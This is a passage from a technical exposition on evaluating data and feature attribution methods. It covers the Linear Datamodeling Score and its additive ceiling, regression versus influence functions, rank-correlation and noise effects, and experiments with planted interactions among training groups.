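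Matching t to p guarantees the highest correlation, but a method can still do poorly when t is only close to p, because a curve can bend sharply between the two values. A mismatch does not always lower the correlation much. The correlation depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, so it stays the same if all the curves rise or fall by the same factor. Even a change in the order of the scores can have little effect. For v = z₁z₂z₃ + 0.3·z₄, unit 4 has the highest Banzhaf value (0.3 against 0.25) but the lowest Shapley value (0.3 against 0.33). At p = 0.5 the Banzhaf values are the best possible scores, but the Shapley values still have a method factor of 0.99.

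### Why regression on random subsets comes out on top

The additive prediction with the smallest mean squared error sets the ceiling, and least-squares regression estimates that prediction. A method that fits its scores by least squares to the outcomes of random removals therefore approaches the ceiling as the number of subsets grows, if it uses the same p and the same way of removing units as the metric.

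Methods of this kind exist for all three types of unit. For training data, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They recorded each network's margin on a test image (its raw output for the correct class minus its highest for any other class), then fitted a linear regression to predict the margin from which training images were present. For input features, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe LIME's scores as the coefficients of a linear regression in the neighborhood of one input. For model components, Shah and colleagues developed COAR (component attribution via regression), which outscores its baselines on trained networks.

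Park and colleagues acknowledge the advantage when they introduce the LDS. They write that its definition immediately suggests an "optimal" approach, at least for maximizing the LDS, which is the regression of Ilyas and colleagues. They also call this regression an "oracle" of sorts, since it predicts well but can require tens or hundreds of thousands of retrained models.

The number of models matters because the regression has one coefficient to estimate per unit. With m subsets, d units, an additive share A and no training noise, a standard approximation for ordinary least squares gives

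method factor ≈ 1 / √(1 + d(1−A) / ((m−d)A)).

For 50,000 training examples and an additive share of one half, this value is 0.91 with 300,000 subsets and 0.71 with 100,000. With fewer subsets than examples, ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Regression is optimal only in the limit of many subsets. With too little data, a gradient-based method that needs only a few trained models can easily beat it.

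Researchers add a penalty on large coefficients to reduce this estimation error. Saunshi and colleagues worked out the effects of the two common penalties with unlimited data. A penalty on squared coefficients shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which leaves the correlation at the ceiling. The penalty that Ilyas and colleagues used, on absolute values, moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. This changes the scores' relative sizes, so the correlation can stay slightly below the ceiling no matter how many models researchers train.

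The choice of subsets matters too. LIME gives more weight to perturbed inputs that resemble the original, which has much the same effect as raising p. For example, if each removed unit multiplies the weight by a constant w < 1, sampling at p = 0.5 is equivalent to sampling at p = 1/(1+w). Lin and colleagues mix many retention fractions in one regression and rescale each present-or-absent indicator according to the p that produced its subset. Without this rescaling, fractions near 0.5 would get too much weight, because presence varies most there. The rescaled regression's coefficients equal, up to a known constant, the average of gᵢ(t) over the chosen mixture. A uniform mixture gives Shapley values.

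Shapley values are the solution to a regression, but not the one that corresponds to a metric with a single p. Game theorists have long known a related result. Marichal and Mathonet credit Charnes and colleagues with showing that, under particular weights on the coalitions, the Shapley value is the best additive approximation whose scores add up to the value of the full set. They credit Hammer and Holzman with showing that the Banzhaf value is the best additive approximation when all coalitions are weighted equally and the scores don't have to add up to that value.

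### Gradients and influence functions

Gradient-based scores describe behavior near the full set. The influence-function formula in Park and colleagues multiplies the gradient of the output, the inverse of the training loss's curvature matrix and the gradient of the example's own loss, all evaluated at the model trained on all the examples. For features, the corresponding calculation multiplies an input feature by the gradient at the unaltered input. Both are first-order expansions, so they most resemble leave-one-out, at t = 1.

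Influence function scores can differ from leave-one-out effects because removing an example is not a tiny change. Cherian's *Data Attribution* compares the two for linear regression. The formula for the exact effect of dropping a point divides by 1 minus the point's leverage, which measures how strongly the point pulls the fit toward itself. The influence function omits this division, so it understates the effect of high-leverage points.

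A small ridge regression shows what this does to the metric. The model has two parameters, θ_A and θ_B. Two identical training examples have the target θ_A = 1, and a third has the target θ_B = 1. A penalty of 0.1 times each squared parameter shrinks both toward zero, so a parameter with s examples has the fitted value s/(s + 0.1). The output of interest is θ_A + θ_B.

| Scores | Each duplicate | Single example | Pearson correlation at p = 0.5 |
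|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.083 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.043 | 0.909 | 0.79 |
| Best additive scores at p = 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.909 | 0.93 |

The influence function estimates leave-one-out poorly, giving the single example less than a tenth of its true effect. It still gets the higher correlation because it understates the single example more than the duplicates, which happens to bring the ratio between them closer to the best one. At p = 0.9 the advantage disappears and both lists score 0.95. A higher correlation with random removals therefore does not prove that a method estimates single removals more accurately.

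Some gradient methods evaluate gradients outside the neighborhood of the full set. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. Marichal and Mathonet extend v from subsets to fractional levels of presence by interpolation, and gᵢ(t) is the slope of this extended function when every unit is present at level t. Integrating gᵢ(t) from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. Integrated gradients instead integrates the slope of the network's own response to intermediate inputs, which usually differs from the interpolation. For training data, *Integrated Influence* (2025) likewise accumulates importance along a path. Computing gradients on models trained on random halves of the data moves the point of expansion to around t = 0.5.

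### The charge of circularity

A test looks circular if one of the methods it compares was fitted to the quantity it measures. Zhou and Shah make this point about explanation metrics in general. Any metric that takes a list of scores and returns a number can also define the best explanation as the list that maximizes it, a property they call "solvability". Conversely, any attribution method defines a metric on which it ranks first, such as closeness to its own output.

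A simple example is occlusion, the leave-one-out method for words, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone. One existing metric compares a method's ranking of words with these same effects, so occlusion gets a perfect 1.000. For a classifier of film-review sentiment, the next best method, LIME, reached 0.527. This gap is not evidence that occlusion explains the classifier better in any other sense.

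The same reasoning applies only partly to regression and the LDS. With enough subsets, regression is guaranteed to outscore other additive methods, so its lead alone is uninformative. But researchers test the fitted scores on subsets left out of the fit, and the correlation will be low if interactions dominate or the sample was too small. A score of 0.95 on these subsets shows that sums predict the model's output well under that kind of removal. The regression can also serve as a reference for methods that need less computation, which is how Park and colleagues treat it.

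The best reply to the charge is that a method can legitimately be fitted to the target when the target is what one wants to know. If the question is how an output varies when a random half of the training data is removed, the best additive answer is, by definition, the regression on such removals. The method should then be tested on new removals, just as a weather model fitted to past weather should be tested on new days.

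Zhou and Shah's experiments also show that scores tuned to one metric can do well on another. They searched for word rankings that maximize a combined measure of how fast the prediction falls when the top-ranked words are removed and how fast it recovers when only those words are present. The search reached 0.720 on this measure, against 0.649 for LIME. It also came first on a metric it was not tuned for, changing the classifier's decision after removing 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. However, both metrics remove words according to their scores rather than at random.

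### Questions that random removals do not settle

The reply is limited because people use attribution scores for more than predicting random removals. For the function v = (z₁ or z₂) + 0.3·z₃, the best list depends on the question. Each question starts from the full set, where the output is 1.3.

| Question | True value | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Best additive scores, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
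| Drop in output when unit 1 is absent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drop in output when units 1 and 2 are absent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total output to divide among the units | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The list with the highest correlation at p = 0.9 gives the wrong answer in every row. Leave-one-out is right about removing one redundant unit, and Shapley values are right about removing both. (Shapley values succeed for the pair only because it does not interact with unit 3.)

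The last row concerns fair credit. Cherian treats game-theoretic attribution, such as Shapley values for training data, as a separate category from predictive attribution, which includes influence functions and datamodels. The game-theoretic approach starts from principles, such as giving nothing to a unit that never changes the outcome and equal scores to two units that always have the same effect. Shapley values also distribute the whole output. Lin and colleagues point out that averages of gᵢ(t) over other mixtures of t generally lack this property. If units 1 and 2 were two publishers supplying the same archive, payment by the best scores at p = 0.9 would give each of them a third of what unit 3 receives, although the archive accounts for 1 of the total output of 1.3. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the payment and can't be determined from correlations with random removals.

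Trained models show similar conflicts between criteria. In Zhou and Shah's tests, occlusion scored perfectly on the metric that it solves, but got 0.469 on the combined measure, compared with 0.649 for LIME. They also assigned random labels to reviews and swapped common words to indicate the label, so a classifier trained on these reviews had to rely on the swapped words. When reviews of both classes contained swaps, occlusion put 40% of the relevant words at the top of its ranking, the lowest figure of the six methods, compared with 65% for Shapley-based scores. Redundancy may be the reason, since many swapped words carried the same information and removing one would change little.

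Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, found a different conflict, between minimizing infidelity and keeping attributions stable under small changes to the input. They combined the output of several attribution methods, choosing the weights to minimize infidelity. Because infidelity is a squared error, this is a restricted form of the regression that fits one weight per method rather than one score per feature. On VGG16, an image classifier, the combination was less stable than a plain average of the methods, with a sensitivity of 0.644 against 0.596 (lower is better). Choosing the weights for stability instead reduced sensitivity to 0.424.

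Fitted scores can still transfer to deliberate removals. Ilyas and colleagues used their regression on random halves of the training set to pick the training images that most supported each test prediction. For each of half the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make the model misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4% of the training set. Their predictions also correlated with outcomes on training sets unlike those used for the fit. They fitted scores at several retention fractions because the most useful fraction varied with the application.

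The evidence for this success comes from testing the chosen removals themselves, not from the correlation on random ones. Researchers already have separate tests for several such uses. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists the LDS, correlation with leave-one-out effects, and brittleness, which concerns how few removals change a prediction. It treats detecting mislabeled examples and selecting training data as further, application-specific tests.

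## Effects that hide or imitate interactions: rank correlation, output scale and noise

The two-factor form of the score assumes Pearson correlation and noiseless outcomes, but the LDS uses rank correlation, and its outcomes vary with the random seed used in training. Rank correlation can hide interactions, so a high LDS does not show that effects are additive. Noise lowers the score even when effects are additive. The choice of output, such as a probability or a margin, also matters because effects can be additive on one scale and interact on another.

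### What rank correlation ignores

Spearman correlation depends only on order, so applying a strictly increasing function to the outcomes leaves it unchanged. The LDS is therefore 1 whenever v(S) = h(τ(S)) for some strictly increasing function h, even if v(S) is not a sum.

Take the model with four additive effects of 4, 4, 1 and −1, and let the output be the exponential of their sum.

| Units kept | Sum of effects | Output |
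|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 8 | 2,981 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 148 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 148 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |

The units now interact strongly. Replacing unit 3 with unit 2 adds 2,833 to the output if the other unit kept is unit 1, but only 19 if it is unit 4. The Spearman correlation between the sums and the outputs is still 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.76, and no list of scores can raise it above 0.79.

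For example, a language model's perplexity is the exponential of its average loss per token, so the LDS is the same for both when one model is trained per subset. When several models are trained per subset, the LDS can differ slightly, because their mean perplexity is not the exponential of their mean loss.

Spearman correlation can also miss redundancy. Suppose two training documents state the same fact. Either one alone raises the output from 0 to 0.9, and both raise it to 1. The second document adds only a ninth as much as the first, but giving the two documents equal scores still puts the subsets in the right order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation at p = 0.5 is 0.87.

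This changes when a third unit adds a fixed effect of 0.3. Document 2 alone gives 0.9 and unit 3 alone gives 0.3, so document 2 must have the higher score to rank them correctly. But when document 1 is already present, adding document 2 gives 1.0 and adding unit 3 gives 1.2, so unit 3 must have the higher score. No set of scores satisfies both conditions, so the Spearman correlation can't reach 1. Equal scores for all three units still give a correlation of 0.96 at p = 0.5, so the interaction lowers the highest achievable correlation only slightly.

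The same problem arises in other sciences. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some monotone transformation can remove an interaction if the lines on its graph do not cross, but none can if they cross. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of how genes and environments interact, gives the example of XOR, where a gene raises an outcome in one environment and lowers it in another. The gene does so on every scale. Strictly increasing transformations cannot remove a complete OR either, because the second copy has no effect and a zero effect stays zero.

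Another result from genetics helps to rule out a change of scale as the explanation. *The geometry of G × E* proves that a convex increasing transformation of an additive outcome can produce interactions in only one direction relative to the main effects. If some pairs of helpful units are redundant and others are complementary, no such transformation can account for both. An S-shaped curve, like the one that classifiers' output probabilities follow, can still do so because it is convex at the bottom and concave at the top.

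### Probability against margin

The threshold example of Saunshi and colleagues, in which the effect of deleting a group far exceeds the sum of its members' effects, is a limiting case of an S-shaped curve. Saunshi and colleagues let the probability of the correct label depend on a set A of closely related training examples:

f(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(a(S) − β))),

where a(S) is the share of A that is present, β is the threshold and α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, the curve approaches a sudden jump from 0 to 1. Well above the threshold, removing one example changes almost nothing, while removing enough of them takes the probability from near 1 to near 0.

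The log-odds of the correct label are log(f/(1−f)) = α(a(S) − β). This is linear in the number of examples present, so on this scale each example has the same effect regardless of which others are present, and the group's effect is exactly the sum of the individual effects.

Suppose A contains ten examples, with α = 20 and β = 0.5. Each example then adds 2 to the log-odds, which are 10 when all ten are present.

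| Examples removed | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds | Probability | Drop in probability | Sum of the single drops in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0014 |
| 8 | −6 | 16 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.0023 |

Removing eight examples together lowers the probability by about 430 times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. On the log-odds scale, each single removal causes a drop of 2, and the eight drops add up to the drop of 16 from removing them together.

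Random removals give a similar contrast. If each example stays with probability p = 0.9, the best possible Pearson correlation is 1 for the log-odds and 0.42 for the probability. At p = 0.5 it is 0.94 for the probability, because the subsets are then spread over the steep part of the curve as well as its flat top. The best possible Spearman correlation is 1 in all these cases. Someone who computed Pearson correlations on probabilities at p = 0.9 would therefore conclude that the examples interact heavily, but would find no sign of it in the LDS computed from the same models.

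A perfect LDS means that the sums put the subsets in the right order, but predicting whether the model still classifies the test example correctly after eight removals also requires the curve that converts sums into probabilities.

Researchers who fit or test additive scores for classifiers usually use a margin as the model output. Ilyas and colleagues use a difference between raw outputs, and Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class. Park and colleagues chose log-odds because the training loss then takes the form of a logistic regression, for which good attribution formulas exist. Neither group originally chose its margin to make effects additive.

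Ilyas and colleagues wanted an output that varies and has well-behaved noise. Their models always classified more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly or always incorrectly, so correctness did not vary for a regression to fit on those images. They also trained 200 models on the same random subset and tested, for each test image, whether the outputs followed a normal distribution. The tests rejected normality almost every time for correctness, the probability of the correct class and the loss, but found no evidence against it for the margin.

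Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this choice may explain part of the additivity that Ilyas and colleagues observed. Their example shows only that this is possible, because they built the function so that its log-odds are a sum. If a network's margin rises by the same amount whether one or both copies of a document are present, switching from probability to margin does not remove the redundancy.

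Output scale matters more for Sensitivity-n and the component correlation. Both use Pearson correlation, so their results can change when a researcher measures a class probability instead of the raw output it is computed from, even if the network, the removals and the scores stay the same.

### How retraining noise lowers the score

Two models trained on the same subset can give different outputs because their initial weights and the order of their training examples differ. Vary and colleagues write the output of one training run as F(S) + ε, where F(S) is the average over seeds and the noise ε averages to zero for every subset. The noise-to-signal ratio is λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², where σ_ε² is the variance of the noise and σ_F² is the variance of F(S) across subsets.

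The usual remedy is to train R models per subset and average their outputs. This average has variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. Its covariance with the summed scores τ(S) is the same as that of F(S), provided the noise is independent of the scores, because positive and negative errors cancel. Only the denominator of the correlation grows, so

corr(τ, average of R runs) = corr(τ, F) × 1/√(1 + λ/R).

Training more subsets does not remove this factor. It makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate settles on the lowered value.

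Vary and colleagues measured λ in three settings, training every model on a random half of the data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Both language tasks had 20 seeds for each of 400 subsets. The table shows the median λ over test examples and the resulting factor.

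| Setting | Median λ | Factor, R = 1 | Factor, R = 5 | Factor, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, the random seed causes more than three times as much variance in a typical output as the choice of training images. Perfect scores for a perfectly additive model would get a Pearson correlation of only 0.77 with five seeds per subset, the number that Park and colleagues use. Equally perfect scores would get 0.98 on QNLI. This gap could easily be mistaken for a difference in how strongly training examples interact. The language models were probably less noisy because all the runs in a setting started from the same pretrained weights.

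Some evaluations use only one seed per subset. The documentation page *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* for quanda, a library of attribution benchmarks, describes ready-made tests that do this with 100 subsets. If the CIFAR models in these tests were as noisy as those of Vary and colleagues, the best achievable score on a typical test image would be about 0.48.

The score for one output now has three factors:

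**Pearson score = (correlation with the best additive prediction) × (ceiling) × 1/√(1 + λ/R).**

Dividing an observed score by the noise factor gives the product of the ceiling and the method factor. Since the method factor is at most 1, this product is a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from sampling error. Suppose a method scores 0.70 on a CIFAR-10 output with λ = 3.43 and R = 5. Without noise it would score 0.91, so the additive share must be at least 0.83. On a QNLI output with λ = 0.19, the same 0.70 becomes only 0.71, so the lower bound on the additive share is 0.51.

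Masking an input or ablating a component doesn't involve retraining. The network is fixed and gives the same output each time, so λ is zero and the third factor is 1, unless the researcher fills in the missing features with random values. This adds noise, which more draws can average out.

### Fixing the seed

Researchers can also remove retraining noise by fixing all randomness in training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the same initial weights and data order for every subset, so the output depends only on which examples are present. They aim to predict how one specific model would have behaved with different training data, rather than how new models would behave on average.

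Fixing the seed makes λ zero, but it also changes v(S). ε becomes a definite function of the subset, and the attribution method has to predict it too. If ε depends erratically on the subset, it adds interactions and lowers the ceiling, so variance that used to count as noise can now count as interaction.

Whether this happens depends on the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom restrict their method to "smooth" procedures, in which a small change in an example's weight has a well-behaved effect on the output. They warn that many standard procedures are not smooth and that additive methods can't predict these well. For smooth procedures, their exact influence function achieved an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 when they removed a random 1% of the training images, but the score fell as they removed more. Retraining added no noise, and they attribute the decline to curvature, meaning that the output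 is no longer close to a linear function of the examples' weights.

### Correcting for noise with two seeds

Vary and colleagues keep the noise but estimate its size and subtract it, a correction that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. The procedure needs at least two seeds per subset:

1. Compute the variance of the outputs across seeds within each subset, and average it over subsets. This estimates σ_ε².
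2. Average the outputs within each subset, and compute the variance of these averages across subsets. This estimates σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.
3. Subtract the estimate of σ_ε²/R to get an estimate of σ_F².
4. Compute the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

With λ = 3.43 and two seeds, the variance of the averages is 2.7 times the variance of the signal. Correcting for this noise raises a measured correlation of 0.40 to 0.40 × √2.7, or about 0.66.

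The correction saves much computation. For a fixed number of training runs N, using more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that with a good balance between the two, the error of plain averaging shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/3), while the corrected estimate achieves N^(−1/2) with a fixed number of seeds. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds substantially reduced the bias that remained even after averaging 20 seeds. To reproduce the usual five-seed score, including its noise, Vary and colleagues needed between a fifth and a half as many training runs.

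Attribution scores can also be noisy, for instance because the method computes gradients on a single trained model. Averaging the scores from E such models reduces this noise. The remaining noise multiplies the correlation by a factor of the same form, 1/√(1 + c/E), where c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the method's predictions. This loss belongs to the method factor because it comes from the scores, not the outcomes. An improvement from averaging more models is therefore not evidence about interactions.

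### Bias from using few subsets

Spearman correlation has a further bias when the number of subsets, M, is small. Its expected value in a sample differs from its true value ρ by

3(κ − ρ)/(M + 1),

where κ is Kendall's correlation, the probability that two random subsets have the same order in both lists minus the probability that they have opposite orders. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero than Spearman's, so small samples tend to understate the LDS.

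For jointly Gaussian data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, Spearman's correlation is 0.48 and Kendall's is 0.33. The sample estimate of Spearman's correlation has a bias of −0.04 with 10 subsets and −0.004 with 100. This bias hardly affects a standard evaluation, but it matters when there are few subsets. Averaging over thousands of test examples doesn't remove it because it has the same sign in nearly all of them.

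Vary and colleagues remove the small-sample bias with a classical formula, ((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3κ̂)/(M − 2), where ρ̂ and κ̂ are the sample Spearman and Kendall correlations over M subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction estimated the score from all 300 as accurately as 96 without it.

### Why near-Gaussian outcomes do not prove additivity

The noise correction works on Pearson correlation, whereas the LDS uses Spearman. To convert one to the other, Vary and colleagues assume that the summed scores and the outcomes are jointly Gaussian, which gives

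Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2).

By this formula, the perfect additive method that gets a Pearson correlation of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 would have an LDS of about 0.75.

They checked the assumption in 220 settings that varied the dataset, the attribution method and the amount of averaging. Averaged over test examples, Pearson and Spearman correlations differed by at most about 0.02, and the difference was within 0.006 of what Gaussian data would produce. The conversion therefore works well in practice, though further tests found departures from a Gaussian distribution on QNLI and WikiText-2. On WikiText-2, the departures grew as more seeds were averaged, so noise did not cause them.

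The small differences between the two correlations suggest that rank correlation's invariance to increasing transformations had little effect in these settings. A strongly curved transformation, like the exponential in the four-unit example, would usually have made them differ more.

Summed scores and outcomes can look jointly Gaussian even when training examples interact, so this pattern is not evidence of additive effects. If the two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the average outcome is a linear function of the summed scores, but individual outcomes still scatter around that line, and interactions can cause the scatter. In the earlier example with 100 units, every pair has a small interaction. If the signs of these interactions are random, they add up to a nearly Gaussian variable that is nearly independent of the best additive prediction. The sums and outcomes would then look jointly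 Gaussian with a correlation of 0.82, although interactions account for a third of the variance.

An additive model can also fail the Gaussian check. If one training example has a much larger effect than all the others combined, the outcomes fall into two clusters depending on whether that example was removed.

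## Experiments with interactions planted in advance

In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance how strongly the units interact, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from summing the attributions. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a task with known interactions. Heidari and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind. They planted redundancy and complementarity in training data and compared summed scores with direct predictions on the same subsets. The tests for input features use hand-built networks or decision trees and are less informative about interactions.

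### A task with redundant and complementary training groups

In this task, a model has to follow a chain of three relations. Each relation adds a fixed number to an integer between 0 and 30, wrapping around after 30. For example, if the chain starts at 2 and the relations add 4, 7 and 3, the results are 6, 13 and 16. The model receives only a token for each relation and has to learn from training examples which number that relation adds.

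The units are groups of training examples. In the versions with eight and twelve groups, each chain needs three relations, and two groups supply each relation. The two groups that supply a relation are redundant, and the three relations are complementary, so the model should succeed on a chain only if the subset contains at least one group from each pair (1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6). This is the four-unit example with a third pair added. The remaining groups (two of the eight, or six of the twelve) are irrelevant to that chain.

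The design isolates these interactions. Both suppliers of a relation contain the same examples, which enter the training set only once, so a second supplier adds nothing. Each required relation appears separately in training, and the test combines them. If a relation has no supplier in the subset, its token behaves like "add zero". Heidari and colleagues chose the numbers so that missing relations can't cancel out to give the right answer by accident.

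For each subset S, an eight-layer transformer was trained from scratch for 1,000 steps. Runs with the same seed started from the same initial weights. The outcome v(S) is the log-probability of the correct final number, averaged over all 31 starting numbers.

They then fitted several kinds of model to predict v(S) from the groups present. The polynomial models add products for pairs or triples of groups to the linear model's sum. A kernel model predicts v(S) from the outcomes of similar subsets. Tensor networks compress the table of all 2^d outcomes into products of small factors, so they can represent interactions among many groups with few parameters.

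### Direct predictions and summed scores

Heidari and colleagues tested each fitted model's direct predictions and the sums of its attribution scores, which were its exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation of each with the retrained outcomes. For the sums, this is the LDS.

| Fitted model | 8 groups, summed | 8 groups, direct | 12 groups, summed | 12 groups, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
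| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Polynomial, pairs | 0.377 | 0.730 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Polynomial, triples | 0.381 | 0.735 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Tensor network, CP | 0.282 | 0.571 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 | 0.031 | 0.164 |
| Hierarchical Tucker (a tree-shaped tensor network) | 0.403 | 0.755 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Tensor train built from polynomials | 0.376 | 0.734 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

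On eight groups, the nonlinear models' direct predictions have correlations between 0.57 and 0.76. Summing the same models' Shapley values instead gives correlations between 0.28 and 0.40, close to the linear model's 0.34. The linear model's correlation does not drop because its direct prediction is already a sum.

Summing also changes one comparison between models. The CP network predicts subsets much better than the linear model (0.571 against 0.341), but has a lower LDS (0.282 against 0.341). Its LDS had a standard deviation of 0.135 across repeats, so this reversal is uncertain. The order of the other nonlinear models barely changes.

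### Why the scores fall by about half

The ceiling for the ideal version of the eight-group task accounts for most of this drop. Suppose v(S) is 1 if all three relations have a supplier and 0 otherwise. The test keeps four of the eight groups, so there are 70 possible subsets.

| Relevant groups kept | Subsets | Subsets with all three relations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 0.8 |
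| 3 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The six relevant groups are interchangeable, so the best additive prediction depends only on how many of them the subset contains. The success rate rises by 0.4 with each one. This prediction explains 0.069 of the total variance of 0.24, so the additive share is 0.29 and the ceiling is 0.53. The exact Shapley values, 1/6 for each relevant group and 0 for the other two, reach this ceiling.

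The observed ratios are close to it. For the seven nonlinear models, the summed correlation is 0.49 to 0.53 times the direct correlation. Better additive scores could therefore have recovered little of the loss.

The ceiling does not explain why the direct correlations stay below 0.76. One reason is that Spearman correlation counts small differences between outcomes as well as large ones. The real outcomes are log-probabilities, so two successful subsets rarely tie. If the order of subsets within the successes and within the failures is unpredictable, even a perfect prediction of which subsets succeed has a Spearman correlation of only √(3q(1−q)), where q is the share that succeed. Here q = 0.4, which gives 0.85. Exact Shapley sums would then have a correlation of 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.45.

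The pair polynomial does almost as well as the more complex models, although the ideal outcome depends on six groups at once. On subsets of four groups, pair terms can explain 88% of the ideal outcome's variance, compared with 29% for single-group terms. Most of the information missing from the sums is therefore about pairs, mainly whether two groups in a subset redundantly supply the same relation.

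### Twelve groups and rare successes

The twelve-group test is much harder. It uses all 220 subsets of three groups, and the models were fitted without any subsets of that size. A subset of three succeeds only if it contains exactly one supplier of each relation, as 8 of the 220 do.

Nearly all the correlations are close to zero. The exception is the tensor train's direct predictions, which reach 0.164, compared with 0.031 for its summed Shapley values. By the same calculation as before, a perfect prediction of the eight successes would reach only about 0.32, about twice the tensor train's result, and exact Shapley sums would reach about 0.11.

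A separate test confirms that the tensor train had learned more about the interactions than its LDS indicates. Heidari and colleagues used each fitted model to rank all 220 triples by the strength of their predicted three-way interaction, then checked whether the eight useful triples came near the top. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.762 for the tensor train and 0.318 for the triple polynomial, although both models have an LDS of 0.031. The polynomial did slightly better at recommending subsets of four groups. All of its top three choices per chain contained every relation, compared with 98% for the tensor train.

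The eight-group results come from only one training seed, and the twelve-group results from only two. The 20 repeats of the eight-group results vary only which subsets the models were fitted to. Heidari and colleagues also built the task to have strong interactions, and its redundancy is exact because duplicate examples enter the training set once. The results therefore show how much summing can lose, but they don't measure the usual loss.

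The choice of Shapley values is another limit. The LDS can be computed from any list of scores, and Heidari and colleagues describe the use of Shapley values as their own convention. Shapley values are the best additive scores in the ideal task, but other scores might have done better for the imperfect fitted models. The comparison also leaves out influence functions and other gradient-based methods.

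### Predicting the removal of a whole source

Heidari and colleagues also used a version with 24 groups to test deliberate removals. In this version, each chain depends on two relations with three suppliers each, and every model learns the third relation from background data. The subsets include each group independently with probability 0.5. The models also include a correction for subset size, so even the "linear" model is not purely additive.

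The table gives the prediction error on 256 new subsets as a fraction of the outcome's variance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The last column gives the typical error, in log-probability, when predicting the effect of removing every supplier of one relation from the full set.

| Fitted model | Error, 512 subsets observed | Error, 1,024 subsets observed | Joint-removal error, 1,024 observed |
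|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Polynomial, pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Polynomial, sparse triples | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the data hardly improves the linear model, as expected if it is already near its limit. In the ideal version of this task, additive effects account for 0.40 of the variance, so no sum of fixed scores could bring the error below 0.60. The tensor train reaches an error of 0.071, so most of the remaining variance is predictable.

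As in the earlier examples with redundant units, additive scores overstate the effects of single removals and understate the effects of joint ones. In the ideal task, the best additive scores at p = 0.5 predict a drop of 0.22 for removing one supplier from the full set, where the true drop is 0, and a drop of 0.66 for removing all three suppliers of a relation, where the true drop is 1.

Accuracy on random subsets does not guarantee accuracy on these removals. The sparse triple polynomial predicts random subsets much better than the linear model does, but its joint-removal error is more than twice the linear model's. Random subsets contain about half of the groups, whereas the joint removals start from all 24, so the models have to extrapolate. The tensor train also needed enough data to outperform the linear model on joint removals. With 256 observed subsets, its error was 2.61, slightly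 worse than the linear model's 2.56.

### How the additive share changes during training

Heidari and colleagues also tracked interactions during training. Their data were arithmetic expressions with two to five operators, and they split the examples for each number of operators into two random halves. This gave eight groups, and they trained models on all 256 subsets of these groups with three seeds. Because they knew the outcome for every subset, they did not need a fitted model.

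On five-operator expressions, interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variance during training, but only about 22% at the end. All subsets had equal weight, which is the same as sampling at p = 0.5, so the ceiling on an additive method's correlation was about 0.58 at its lowest and 0.88 at the end. The two halves of the data were complementary around the time the model learned the task. By the end they were redundant, presumably because either half was then largely sufficient. An additive method could therefore get a much lower correlation on a partly trained model than on the finished one, even if its attribution scores were the best possible for both.

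### Image networks with weights set by hand

For input features, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested Sensitivity-n on networks whose relevant pixels they knew. They set the networks' weights by hand because a trained network may ignore some of the features designed into its images. In one of their examples, a trained network reached 100% accuracy on images with one object in the center and another at the edge, but used only the object at the edge.

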